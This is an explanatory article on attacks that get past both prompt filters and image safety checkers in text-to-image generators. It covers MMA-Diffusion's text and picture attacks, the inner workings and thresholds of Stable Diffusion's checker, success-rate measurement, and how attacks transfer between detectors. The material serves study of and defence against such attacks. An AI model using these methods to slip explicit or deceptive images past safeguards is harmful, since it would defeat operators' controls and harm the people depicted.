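# Attacks that evade prompt filters and image safety checkers at once

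## How does an image generator check prompts and pictures?

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, and researchers often study it because anyone can download it and inspect its parts. Other generators, such as Midjourney and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, run on their companies' own servers. Generators can produce sexual or violent pictures and convincing fakes of real people, so operators screen both prompts and pictures. A prompt filter checks the user's text and can block it before the generator makes a picture. A safety checker examines the generated picture and can withhold it. Two or more checks run in series form a stack, and any one of them can block a request.

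*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how to get past both checks, by altering text to evade filters and altering pictures to evade a checker. Knowing what each check compares helps explain why such attacks can work.

### One request, from text to picture

When a user enters a harmless prompt, such as "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", the prompt filter checks it first. If the prompt passes, a text encoder converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or picture. Items with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The diffusion model then uses the prompt's embedding to make the picture.

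*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes how a diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures step by step until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise a little at a time. Early versions needed around 1,000 steps, and later ones skip many of them. The text embedding enters the network through cross-attention layers and steers the noise removal toward a picture that matches the prompt. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size.

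The safety checker examines the generated picture. If it finds nothing unsafe, the user gets the picture of the astronaut. Stable Diffusion's checker replaces any picture it flags with a black rectangle.

The prompt filter and the text encoder process the same words separately. The filter may accept a prompt whose embedding is nearly the same as that of a forbidden request, and the diffusion model generates the picture from that embedding. The safety checker may then receive the picture without the prompt.

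Commercial image generators have more layers of checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that can refuse a request before it reaches the image system. A multimodal monitor, which handles text and pictures together, then examines all text and pictures going into the generator and later checks the finished picture. The card also lists a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts, meant to catch malicious edits. The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 listed trained classifiers for the first refusal and no combined analysis.

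### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

Stable Diffusion's text encoder and its safety checker both come from CLIP, a widely used model that puts texts and pictures into one shared embedding space. CLIP has separate encoders for text and pictures, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying texts from the internet. To teach it to match texts with pictures, each training step took a batch of N pairs and pushed the embeddings of the N true pairs together and those of the N² − N wrong pairings apart. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step included more than a billion wrong pairings.

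"Together" and "apart" here refer to cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the caption "a photo of a cat" had the embedding (3, 4), a photo of a cat (4, 3) and a photo of a truck (4, −3). Each has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 between the caption and the cat photo, and (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 between the caption and the truck photo. Doubling the cat photo's numbers to (8, 6) would not change its similarity to the caption, because the numerator and denominator would both double. CLIP therefore scales every embedding to length 1, so that the sum of products equals the cosine similarity (see the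 textbook *Generative Models*, 2026): 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and real scores between a text and a picture are much lower than the ones in this example. *LAION-5B* (2022), a dataset of billions of captioned web pictures, excludes English pairs that scored below 0.28 as poor matches. The scale also depends on the version of CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of such dataset filtering, gives the cut-off for the best-matching 30% of another large web collection as 0.281 with one version and 0.243 with a larger one, ViT-L/14. A score of 0.2 therefore indicates some real connection between a picture and a phrase, even if it looks small.

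### Kinds of prompt filter

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. It is fast and its decisions are easy to explain, but it misses prompts that express a forbidden idea in unlisted words, and it can block innocent uses of listed terms.

A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It scores each new prompt, and the service refuses any that score above a threshold the operator sets. It can respond to phrasing as well as vocabulary, but only for the kinds of content in its training examples. Many operators rent a moderation service from a large provider instead of training their own classifier.

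A general-purpose language model can do the same job by following a written policy, sometimes with a few sample decisions in its instructions. It can take context into account, and the operator can change the policy without retraining, but it is slower. Jin, Weng and colleagues timed several checks in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks on image generators and for the checks against them. A word list took 1 millisecond per prompt, three small trained classifiers took 17 to 31 milliseconds, and the language model Llama Guard 3 took about 1.4 seconds.

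Some filters also measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Strings of word fragments score higher than ordinary sentences, so the measure can expose the garbled prompts that some automated attacks produce. It does little to detect harmful requests written in fluent English.

### Kinds of safety checker

Safety checkers differ in what they look for. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack against three designs. A CLIP-based checker measures how similar the picture's embedding is to those of forbidden concepts. A trained image classifier directly labels the whole picture safe or unsafe. A body-part detector, of which NudeNet is the usual example, locates exposed body parts in the picture.

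Jin and colleagues add vision-language models, which accept a picture with written instructions and can judge it against a policy. These models are the most flexible of the four but can be very slow. In Jin and colleagues' test, LlavaGuard, an open vision-language model, took more than 12 seconds per picture, while the CLIP-based detectors took about 0.2 seconds or less.

These designs can miss different things. An embedding summarises a whole picture, so a small offending detail in a busy scene may barely change it. A body-part detector can find that detail but has no category for a massacre or a forged news photograph. An attack that beats one checker may therefore not beat another, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows which checker was used.

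### Inside Stable Diffusion's checker

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion is the one outsiders understand best, although its makers never documented it. The code was public, but the forbidden concepts appeared in it only as embeddings, lists of numbers with no words attached. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, identified the concepts by running long word lists through the same version of CLIP and looking for embeddings that matched the hidden ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. A plain list later found in an unlinked public repository confirmed the result. The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to spare users the explicit language.

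The checker works as follows:

1. CLIP's picture encoder, in the ViT-L/14 version, converts the generated picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The code computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three "special care" concepts, each with its own threshold. All three describe children.
3. If any of the three scores exceeds its threshold, the code makes the next step stricter by 0.01.
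4. The code computes the similarity to the 17 main concepts, whose thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22. A single score above its threshold is enough to black out the picture.

Suppose a picture scores 0.185 on a concept whose threshold is 0.19. It passes. If the same picture also matches a special-care concept, the effective threshold drops to 0.18 and the checker blacks it out. A special-care match slightly lowers the thresholds for the other 17 concepts but doesn't block a picture by itself. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix reverses this adjustment, but their main text and the released code agree with the account here.)

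All 17 main concepts concern nudity or sex, so the checker was not designed to block violence or gore. It also blocks some harmless images. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) reports getting a black rectangle instead of a picture of dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. The likely cause is that CLIP learned its associations from web pages, so two things can be close together in its embedding space for reasons unrelated to what a picture shows.

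The code has a setting that tightens all the thresholds at once. According to a comment beside it, doing so will block more harmless pictures. A check's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Moving a threshold to lower one tends to raise the other.

A check also works only if someone runs it. Boykis notes that users could download and run a copy of Stable Diffusion with no filter, while the version in the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had the checker built in. Attacks on a stack of checks therefore matter mostly for services, where the operator controls the software and users control only the input.

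### The second input

That input often includes a picture as well as text. In image editing, the user uploads a picture and describes a change. In inpainting, the user also marks a region, and the model regenerates only that region. Some generators also accept an image prompt, which is a reference picture whose content or style the new picture should follow. Shi and colleagues describe the usual mechanism, an adapter that converts the reference picture into an embedding and feeds it to the diffusion model alongside the text.

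A prompt filter checks only the text of a request, so it can work correctly and still miss a request that is objectionable because of the uploaded picture. For example, the text can be innocent on its own while the picture supplies the identity of a real person.

An attacker can also alter a picture more subtly than a prompt. Changing a word usually changes the meaning visibly, but a picture has many thousands of pixels, and each can shift very slightly. A perturbation is a change to a picture's pixels that is too small for people to notice and is chosen to mislead a model. To keep the change that small, researchers limit how much the altered picture can differ from the original, and they usually write this limit as ε (epsilon). Within that limit, an attacker can search for the change that moves the picture's embedding furthest in a useful direction.

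One remedy is to check uploads too, as OpenAI's monitor does. But a system that checks the text and the upload separately still misses requests in which each is acceptable alone but the combination is not, which is presumably why OpenAI added the combined analysis.

### What counts as a successful attack

Attack papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that count as successful, and they disagree about which attempts those are. *JailbreakDiffBench* has a formal definition that makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let p be a forbidden request, J(p) the disguised prompt that an attacker makes from it, and x the picture that the generator produces from J(p). The attack succeeds only if all of these hold:

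1. Filter(J(p)) = 1: the disguised prompt passes the prompt filter.
2. Checker(x) = 1: the picture passes the safety checker.
3. Judge(x) = 1: an independent judge finds the picture harmful.
4. Align(p, x) = 1: the picture matches the original forbidden request.

The fourth condition compares the picture with p, what the attacker originally wanted, rather than with the disguised text. Without it, an attack that asked for one forbidden scene and got an unrelated unpleasant picture would count as a success. Jin and colleagues define alignment as a score from 0 to 1 but require it to equal exactly 1, so in practice anyone who applies the condition has to choose a cut-off. The definition also covers only text. To cover editing, J would have to stand for changes to the uploaded picture as well.

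Each condition for success can only remove attempts from the count, so a paper that drops one will report the same rate or, more usually, a higher one. Suppose that out of 100 disguised prompts, 60 pass the filter, and 50 of the resulting pictures also pass the checker. Of those 50, 20 are harmful, and 12 of the 20 show what the attacker asked for. A paper could report the success rate of this experiment as 60%, 50%, 20% or 12%, depending on which conditions it applies.

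The gaps in published results can be just as wide. Jin and colleagues report a bypass rate, which is the share of attempts that no check blocks, whether or not the resulting picture is harmful. In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attack that uses a language model to reword requests had a bypass rate of 57% but an ASR of only 8.25%, because most of the pictures that got through were harmless. Even that ASR leaves out the fourth condition, which the benchmark scores separately.

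Restoring the fourth condition, that the picture match the request, lowers an attack's success rate less when most of its pictures already match. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) scored the same attack first by counting any unsafe picture, then by also requiring a minimum CLIP similarity to the request. Success against a text classifier fell from 80.00% to 74.74%. Against a generator with built-in steering away from unsafe content, it fell from 55.79% to 47.37%.

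A test can also leave out the requirement that the picture get past an image checker, and this omission is harder to notice. For their text attack on open models, Yang and colleagues counted a success when the prompt got past a word list and an automatic detector then flagged the picture as explicit. One of their three detectors was Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. They therefore counted pictures as successes that any service running this checker would replace with a black rectangle. Their measurement is fair for a service that has only a prompt filter, but it cannot show that an attack evades both a prompt filter and an image checker.

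*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, found that every paper it covered reported an attack success rate (ASR). Some papers used keywords to decide whether an attack had succeeded, while others used a trained classifier or a language model. Some teams have people look at the pictures, which is slower but more convincing. Automatic judges make mistakes, and an attack tuned to fool one image model may also fool a similar model used as the judge.

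### Attempts, access and transfer

Diffusion models start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. To account for this, ASR-N measures the share of prompts for which at least one of N generated pictures succeeds. ASR-4 is never lower than ASR-1 on the same prompts. If every picture had an independent 30% chance of success, ASR-4 would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real gains tend to be smaller because prompts differ. If half of them always worked and the other half never did, ASR-N would stay at 50% however large N became. A high ASR-4 means that an attack often works for someone willing to try repeatedly on a service that allows it, and it shouldn't be compared with another paper's ASR-1.

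Success rates are also hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the system's internals, including the model's numerical weights, and can calculate how each small change to the input would affect a checker's score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's responses, which may be only a yes or no. Papers on black-box attacks often also report the number of requests the attacker needed, called the query budget, because a service can limit requests or suspend an account that keeps triggering refusals.

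These labels apply to each component separately. An attacker might have a full copy of the generator and no information about the checker, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to neither but can download a public encoder similar to the target system's and prepare the attack on that.

Their assumption relies on transfer, which means that an attack prepared on one model also works on another. Transfer is plausible because many systems use CLIP or a similarly trained model, and models that learn from similar data tend to place similar things near each other. Transfer is never certain, and researchers measure it by preparing attacks on one model and counting how many succeed on others. This success rate is often the more relevant figure for a commercial operator, because outsiders rarely have the company's own weights but nearly always have an open model to practise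 on.

Most published tests also evaluate a defence using attacks designed for other defences. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the defence in place. A low success rate for an old attack against a new filter is therefore weak evidence that the filter would resist attackers who had studied it.

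## How did MMA-Diffusion defeat both checks?

MMA-Diffusion combines an attack on the text of a request with an attack on the picture uploaded with it. Yang and colleagues presented it in June 2024 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. They wrote that no earlier attack had got past both a prompt filter and a safety checker while still producing the particular picture the attacker wanted. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*, note that SneakyPrompt, published a month earlier, also aimed to pass both checks. Unlike MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt changed only the words of the request.

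The picture attack works by altering an input picture, so it can be combined with the text attack only in image editing, not when generating a picture from text alone. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the text attack on ordinary text-to-image generation, and the picture attack on inpainting, with and without the text attack. Only the inpainting tests measure whether anything gets past a safety checker.

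MMA-Diffusion also assumes a well-informed attacker, who has a full copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, including its safety checker. It assumes that the prompt filter is a word list. Commercial services hide their internals, so the attacker prepares prompts on the open model and relies on them to work on those services too.

### The text attack

The text attack works because a word list checks the prompt's words, while the generator uses the prompt's embedding. The attack searches for text that contains none of the listed words but whose embedding is as similar as possible, measured by cosine similarity, to that of a forbidden prompt.

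A text encoder produces an embedding for any string, including word fragments and stray punctuation. Because the text doesn't have to be readable, the attacker can choose from far more strings than there are sensible paraphrases, and some of them have embeddings very close to the forbidden prompt's. The published examples are mostly gibberish, but many also contain ordinary words for the forbidden subject that the banned-word list omits, so part of the attack's success comes from gaps in the list.

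Yang and colleagues tested whether the attack depended on gibberish, which looks easy to filter out. They had a language model, GPT-3.5, delete everything that was not a dictionary word, then gave the cleaned prompts to Stable Diffusion. They report an 87% success rate but define it in two ways. In their text, it means that 870 of 1,000 cleaned prompts still produced explicit pictures. In their table, it is the number of cleaned prompts that worked divided by the number of original prompts that had worked. If the original success rate was about 83%, as in their main test, the table's definition would mean that only about 73% of all the prompts still worked after cleaning.

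On either reading, most of the prompts did not need the nonsense. However, the researchers had told the language model to keep intelligible words, even crude sexual ones. The model tidied the text without judging its meaning, so the test doesn't show how the attack would do against a filter that does. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2024) later found in *AdvI2I* that each of four prompt filters cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 100% to 10% or less.

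### The picture attack

The picture attack is less direct, because the attacker alters the uploaded picture but the safety checker examines only the generator's edited version. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation of the upload that will carry through the editing and change how the checker scores the output.

Stable Diffusion's checker compares the output with a set of forbidden concepts and blocks it if any similarity score exceeds that concept's threshold. The attack tries to reduce only the scores that are over their thresholds, while keeping the change to the uploaded image below a fixed size.

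Suppose an edited picture scores 0.22 on one concept and 0.17 on another, and both thresholds are 0.19. The second score is already below its threshold, so the checker will release the picture once the first falls by a little more than 0.03. The picture can still be explicit, and its embedding can still be fairly close to the forbidden concept, because the checker only tests whether each score is above its threshold. The perturbation only has to move the score below that threshold, so it can be small enough for people to miss.

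To calculate such a perturbation, the attacker needs the concept embeddings and the thresholds, which were both in Stable Diffusion's public code. The developers hid the words behind the embeddings, but this gave no protection because the attack doesn't use them. Rando and colleagues recovered those words in a study, from which Yang and colleagues took part of their own word list.

The attack is slow to run. Each uploaded picture needs its own perturbation, which has to be calculated through the generator as well as the checker. The text attack also has to start again for every prompt. Yang and colleagues report about 380 seconds per prompt on a high-end consumer graphics card, while Yan and colleagues measured about 31 minutes on the same model of card. Either delay would slow down anyone who wanted thousands of different pictures, but wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

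### Results for text alone

For the main text test, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 captions from LAION-COCO, a large dataset of picture captions, that an automatic scorer had rated as almost certainly sexual. They disguised each caption, generated four pictures from the disguised version, and counted a success if the text passed the word list and a detector flagged at least one picture as explicit. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this success rate (ASR-4) averaged 83.37% across three detectors, compared with 67.54% when they generated only one picture per prompt.

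MMA-Diffusion then tested the same disguised prompts on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with two text encoders. The average ASR-4 was 73.70%, although the prompts had not been prepared for that model. It was 76.73% against Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that steers pictures away from a set of unsafe concepts.

These numbers are weak evidence of how good the word list was, because Yang and colleagues used the same list both to tell the attack which words to avoid and to filter prompts in the test. Passing the filter was therefore close to guaranteed, and the 83.37% mostly measures how well the disguised text still steers the generator.

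The researchers kept only captions that set off Stable Diffusion's checker in their original wording and stopped doing so once the listed words were removed. This is a sensible control, because it means an explicit picture in the test probably came from the attack and not from the rest of the caption. But it also limits the test to requests that Stable Diffusion would already draw.

The test also used a looser standard than the paper's own definition of success. Yang and colleagues write that an attack succeeds only if the picture matches what the attacker described, but on the open models they counted any picture that a detector flagged as explicit, whether or not it matched.

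The researchers also tested about 1,000 sexually themed prompts that people had written without any automated search. These had an average ASR-4 of 61.27% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the older model was easy to push into explicit output even without an attack. MMA-Diffusion's advantage is much clearer on the newer SDXL, where it scored 73.70% and the human-written prompts scored 7.29%. It also lets the attacker choose the content, which the human-written prompts do not.

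MMA-Diffusion's lead over rival automated attacks is somewhat smaller than the paper reports. For three versions of an earlier attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the printed averages are 4 to 8 points lower than the true averages of the three detector scores listed beside them. The best version should average about 36.9%, not 29.1%. MMA-Diffusion's own average is correct and still far higher.

The number of pictures generated per prompt can greatly affect the success rate. On an open-source version of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Yang and colleagues found a success rate of 4.92% with one picture per prompt and 59.66% with 25. If each picture had an independent 4.92% chance of success, the rate with 25 would have been about 72%, so some prompts probably worked better than others.

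Yan and colleagues repeated the text attack in 2025 with 280 prompts and two pictures for each. On plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded with at least one picture for 92.4% of the prompts. That rate fell to 40.1% against Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting and to 30.1% against a model retrained to forget sexual content. The original test used Safe Latent Diffusion at a medium setting, which probably made the defence look weaker than it can be, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

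### Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai in 2023

The paper's most quoted figures come from tests that Yang and colleagues ran in 2023 on two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. They made ten disguised prompts for each of 30 forbidden requests, which covered six themes. A request counted as a success if at least one of its ten prompts got past the service's moderation and produced a picture that human evaluators considered good and faithful to the request. The attack succeeded on 25 of the 30 requests at Midjourney (83.33%) and 27 at Leonardo.Ai (90.00%).

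The results for individual prompts look very different. In the table below, "passed" is the bypass rate, and "succeeded" is the share of all prompts that both passed and gave at least one acceptable picture out of four.

| Theme | Prompts | Midjourney: passed | Midjourney: succeeded | Leonardo.Ai: passed | Leonardo.Ai: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 50 | 22.00% | 3.96% | 64.00% | 38.00% |
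| Blood | 30 | 55.33% | 27.67% | 100% | 86.67% |
| Horror | 90 | 70.00% | 41.11% | 100% | 85.56% |
| Racism | 30 | 63.33% | 10.00% | 100% | 73.33% |
| Politics | 50 | 66.00% | 42.00% | 100% | 88.00% |
| Public figures | 50 | 100% | 48.57% | 100% | 58.00% |

At Midjourney, 22% of the adult-content prompts (11 of 50) passed, and 18% of those (about two) produced what the attacker wanted, for an overall success rate of 3.96%. The 50 prompts came from five requests, so at most two of those requests can have succeeded. Almost all of the successes behind the headline 83.33% must therefore come from the other themes, where at least 23 of 25 requests succeeded.

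Across all themes, about 32% of prompts succeeded at Midjourney and about 72% at Leonardo.Ai. These totals are approximate because a few of the published percentages don't correspond to a whole number of prompts. Allowing ten tries accounts for the gap between 32% and 83%.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. The rate per prompt measures what share of hostile prompts gets through, while the rate over many tries measures how likely a persistent user is to succeed eventually. Even a 3.96% chance would grow to about 33% over ten independent attempts, so the low figure for adult content is reassuring only if the service notices and stops people who keep trying.

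The results also reflect what each company blocked. Yang and colleagues concluded that Leonardo.Ai's prompt filter looked only for explicit content, which would explain why every prompt on the other five themes passed. Midjourney apparently had no defence against pictures of public figures, but the attack did only moderately well on them because its prompts had to avoid their names. Prompts aimed at Joe Biden, for example, often produced pictures of Barack Obama.

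These results do not show that MMA-Diffusion beat two checks at a commercial service. The researchers used only the text attack, described both services as screening prompts, and could not see what other checks were running. The results are also three years old.

### Results for image editing

Only the editing tests included a safety checker. For ethical reasons, Yang and colleagues used pictures of people who do not exist, taken from Midjourney's gallery. They marked a region of each picture and asked Stable Diffusion to replace it with nudity. They first confirmed that the built-in checker blocked the results, then added the perturbations and tried again.

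An attempt succeeded if the picture passed the checker and human evaluators judged it explicit, which made this test stricter than the one for text. Some attempts failed because the evaluators did not think the picture showed what the attacker had asked for.

The researchers ran the test with a plain prompt, assuming no prompt filter, and again with a disguised prompt that could pass the word list. They also tried the same altered pictures against two other checkers, MHSC and Q16, which they had not prepared the pictures to fool. The table gives ASR-4, with ASR-1 in brackets.

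| Safety checker | Plain prompt | Disguised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker (attack prepared for it) | 88.52% (78.69%) | 85.48% (75.52%) |
| MHSC (unfamiliar) | 30.91% (23.64%) | 29.09% (22.45%) |
| Q16 (unfamiliar) | 20.00% (15.45%) | 20.00% (13.36%) |

The 85.48% is the paper's main evidence that one request can defeat both checks. Adding the word list seems to have cost the attacker about three points. Changing the checker cost far more, since the same pictures succeeded only 20% to 31% of the time against the two unfamiliar ones. (In their running text, Yang and colleagues attach the 30% and 20% figures to the wrong checkers. Later tests also found MHSC the easier of the two to fool, which supports the table.)

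### Do the editing numbers hold up?

Yang and colleagues state that they made 60 adversarial pictures, but their percentages don't fit that number. Out of 60, 53 successes would be 88.33% and 54 would be 90.00%, so the reported 88.52% is impossible. Averaging six evaluators' verdicts over 60 pictures doesn't produce it either. It does match 54 out of 61, and Yan and colleagues, who reused the pictures, count 61 of them.

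The other percentages imply other totals still. The 85.48% for the disguised prompt matches 53 out of 62, and the 30.91% for MHSC matches 17 out of 55. The paper doesn't explain the differences. They are probably harmless, perhaps a few pictures added or dropped between tests, but the columns may not cover exactly the same pictures.

If those fractions are right, the three-point drop in success rate from having to pass the word list corresponds to a single picture, 54 successes against 53. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 9 points to a drop of about 15. The word list could have had no effect on the attacker's success rate, or could have lowered it by several times the reported amount. If both tests used the same pictures, a picture-by-picture comparison could narrow the range, but the paper reports only totals.

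There is also a reason to expect the filter to reduce the attack's success only slightly, whatever the sample size. The attack was designed to avoid every word on the filter's list, so the filter had almost nothing to block. The only likely loss is that a disguised prompt describes the wanted picture a little less well than a plain one. A filter that the attacker did not know, or one that judged meaning, could have blocked many of these requests before the picture attack had any effect.

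The difference between the checkers is much more certain, because it is large enough for even a small experiment to establish. Going from 54 of 61 to 17 of 55 is a drop of about 58 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 43 to 72. The drop for Q16 is even larger.

The rates of 20% to 31% are low for an attack, but high for pictures that nobody had adapted to the checkers in question. An attacker with access to Q16 or MHSC could prepare the perturbations for that checker from the start, and the 88.52% suggests that the rate might then be much higher. The safest conclusion for an operator is that a checker stops most pictures made for a different one, as long as attackers don't have access to it.

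### What later tests found

Two other groups have since run the picture attack. Yan and colleagues used the 61 pictures from the original study. At least one of four pictures succeeded in 83.6% of cases against the built-in checker, 23.0% against MHSC and 16.4% against Q16. All three figures are a little lower than in the original study, but the pattern is the same. Yan and colleagues used automatic detectors, whereas the original study used people, which could explain some of the difference.

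MMA-Diffusion also reports how often all four pictures succeeded. This happened in 60.7% of cases against the built-in checker, which the attack was made for, and in 9.8% and 6.6% of cases against the other two. Most of the attack's successes against those unfamiliar checkers therefore depended on chance, with only some of the four pictures succeeding.

Zeng and colleagues tested an adapted version, in which the perturbation had to work across many pictures and prompts instead of just one. They used NudeNet, the body-part detector, to decide whether a picture was explicit. On Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, the attack succeeded 42.0% of the time with no safety checker and 39.5% with one. On InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a whole picture from written instructions, the figures were 68.5% and 64.5%. The adapted attack was weaker overall, but the checker barely reduced its success rate.

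In the same test on the inpainting model, switching on the checker cut the success rate of the basic version of Zeng and colleagues' own attack, which makes no attempt to avoid the checker, from 82.5% to 10.5%. This is good evidence that the checker stops attacks that ignore it, and that MMA-Diffusion gets past it because it was designed to.

One published statement about MMA-Diffusion looks wrong. In the *Mirage* paper, Shi and colleagues write in a note to a table of earlier attacks that MMA-Diffusion's picture attack "does not bypass the post-generation safety checker". That conflicts with the original 88.52% and with both later tests. It also conflicts with their own introduction, where they write that Yang and colleagues did bypass the checker but needed access to its scores and thresholds. The table may be meant to cover only checkers whose internals the attacker cannot see, which are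 the kind *Mirage* targets. Even then, the statement is too strong, because MMA-Diffusion had success rates of 16% to 31% against the two unfamiliar checkers.

The most realistic test used Runway's commercial inpainting service, which had both a prompt filter and a safety checker. Yan and colleagues tried the 61 cases there with MMA-Diffusion and with their own attack. They report their attack's success rates and its lead over MMA-Diffusion. Subtracting the lead gives MMA-Diffusion a success rate of about 8% to 12% (five to seven cases), depending on which detector judged the pictures. The original study had reported 85.48% against a word list and a checker that the attacker knew in full.

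MMA-Diffusion probably scored low against Runway because it had lost both of its advantages, having been prepared for neither Runway's filter nor its checker. Yan and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, but they do not seem to have run MMA-Diffusion badly, since they got 83.6% with it against the built-in checker.

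## Can one input defeat both checks when the checker is hidden?

MMA-Diffusion did poorly against a commercial service that kept both its checks hidden. Researchers have since built attacks that don't require access to the checker's internals and rely only on whether the service returns an image. These attacks can work, but they often need repeated tries, and nobody has yet shown how well the strongest one works against a full set of defenses.

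### Why a hidden checker is hard to avoid

The attacker wants a picture of the forbidden content that the safety checker is built to detect, so the closer a picture comes to the attacker's target, the more likely the checker is to flag it. If a checker flagged every picture that people would call harmful, no picture could both satisfy the attacker and pass. Attacks therefore depend on harmful pictures that the checker scores below its threshold.

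Attacks often get a picture past the checker that doesn't match what the attacker wanted. Shi and colleagues, who built Mirage, also ran the older text attack SneakyPrompt against the body-part detector NudeNet. It got a picture past the detector in 83% of cases, but the picture also resembled the request in only 26% of all cases. Mirage had the same problem on Kandinsky 2.2, another open image generator. When the target was a text description, it got past each of three checkers every time, but only 51% to 64% of cases counted as successes because the other pictures differed too much from the target.

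Hiding the checker makes it harder to find an input that defeats both checks. A near miss and a hopeless attempt both end in a refusal, so an attacker whose every attempt fails can't tell what to change.

When the checker is hidden, an attacker can prepare the attack on a similar public model and hope that it transfers, or submit many variations and learn from the ones that get through. Most of the attacks below do both.

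### Why different models share blind spots

An attack prepared on one model can work on another because models often make related mistakes. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Models that learn from similar data tend to give similar outputs for the same inputs, even when they work differently inside.

Their simplest example uses two models that always agree. Suppose the first checker turns a picture x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and scores it with a weighted sum:

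f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second checker stores the same information in a scrambled form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and its weights, Qᵀw, undo the scrambling. Its score is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x), the same as the first checker's. The scores are equal for altered pictures too, so any change to the pixels that evades one checker also evades the other.

Adding a change δ directly to the internal numbers, by contrast, shifts the first checker's score by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are usually unequal. If Q is a random rotation and the list has 768 numbers, as in the CLIP version that Stable Diffusion's checker uses, the best such attack on the first checker shifts the second's score by only about 3% as much on average, and is as likely to raise that score as to lower it.

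The same contrast appears in practice, although real checkers don't agree on everything. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on classifiers not used in the attack, while changes to the internal numbers mostly failed to transfer. Altered pictures transferred between vision-language models only when the models already represented pictures similarly.

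Training data can lead two models to arrange features in similar ways internally. A model usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack can exploit the overlaps. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared pairs of models while varying how strongly features in the training data were correlated. Attacks transferred from one model to the other 98% of the time when correlations spanned all the features, 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

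### How often do attacks transfer between detectors?

The most careful measurements come from tests on detectors of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered pictures of people. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training pictures. They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector in turn, then tested the altered pictures on all the others. They counted an attack as successful if a detector that had caught the original fake classified the altered one as real.

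Pictures prepared for one detector with AutoAttack, a standard attack, fooled another detector 7% of the time on average. The average was 20% with CW-EOT, another standard attack, which looks for changes that still work after the picture is slightly shifted or rotated. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when two detectors shared a given property and their other measured properties were held equal.

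| What the two detectors shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of design only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Many safety checkers start from the same few public pretrained models, especially CLIP, so two checkers with different names and different final training can still inherit the same weaknesses. How much this helps an attacker depends on the attack, as the two columns show.

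The low averages can also understate the risk, because they describe an attacker who picks one source detector blindly. Mamede and colleagues tested 60 to 80 altered versions of each picture, leaving out every source detector that had the target's exact design or its complete set of training fakes. Even so, at least one version fooled the target for 64% of pictures on average. That figure applies to an attacker who can submit every version and see which gets through.

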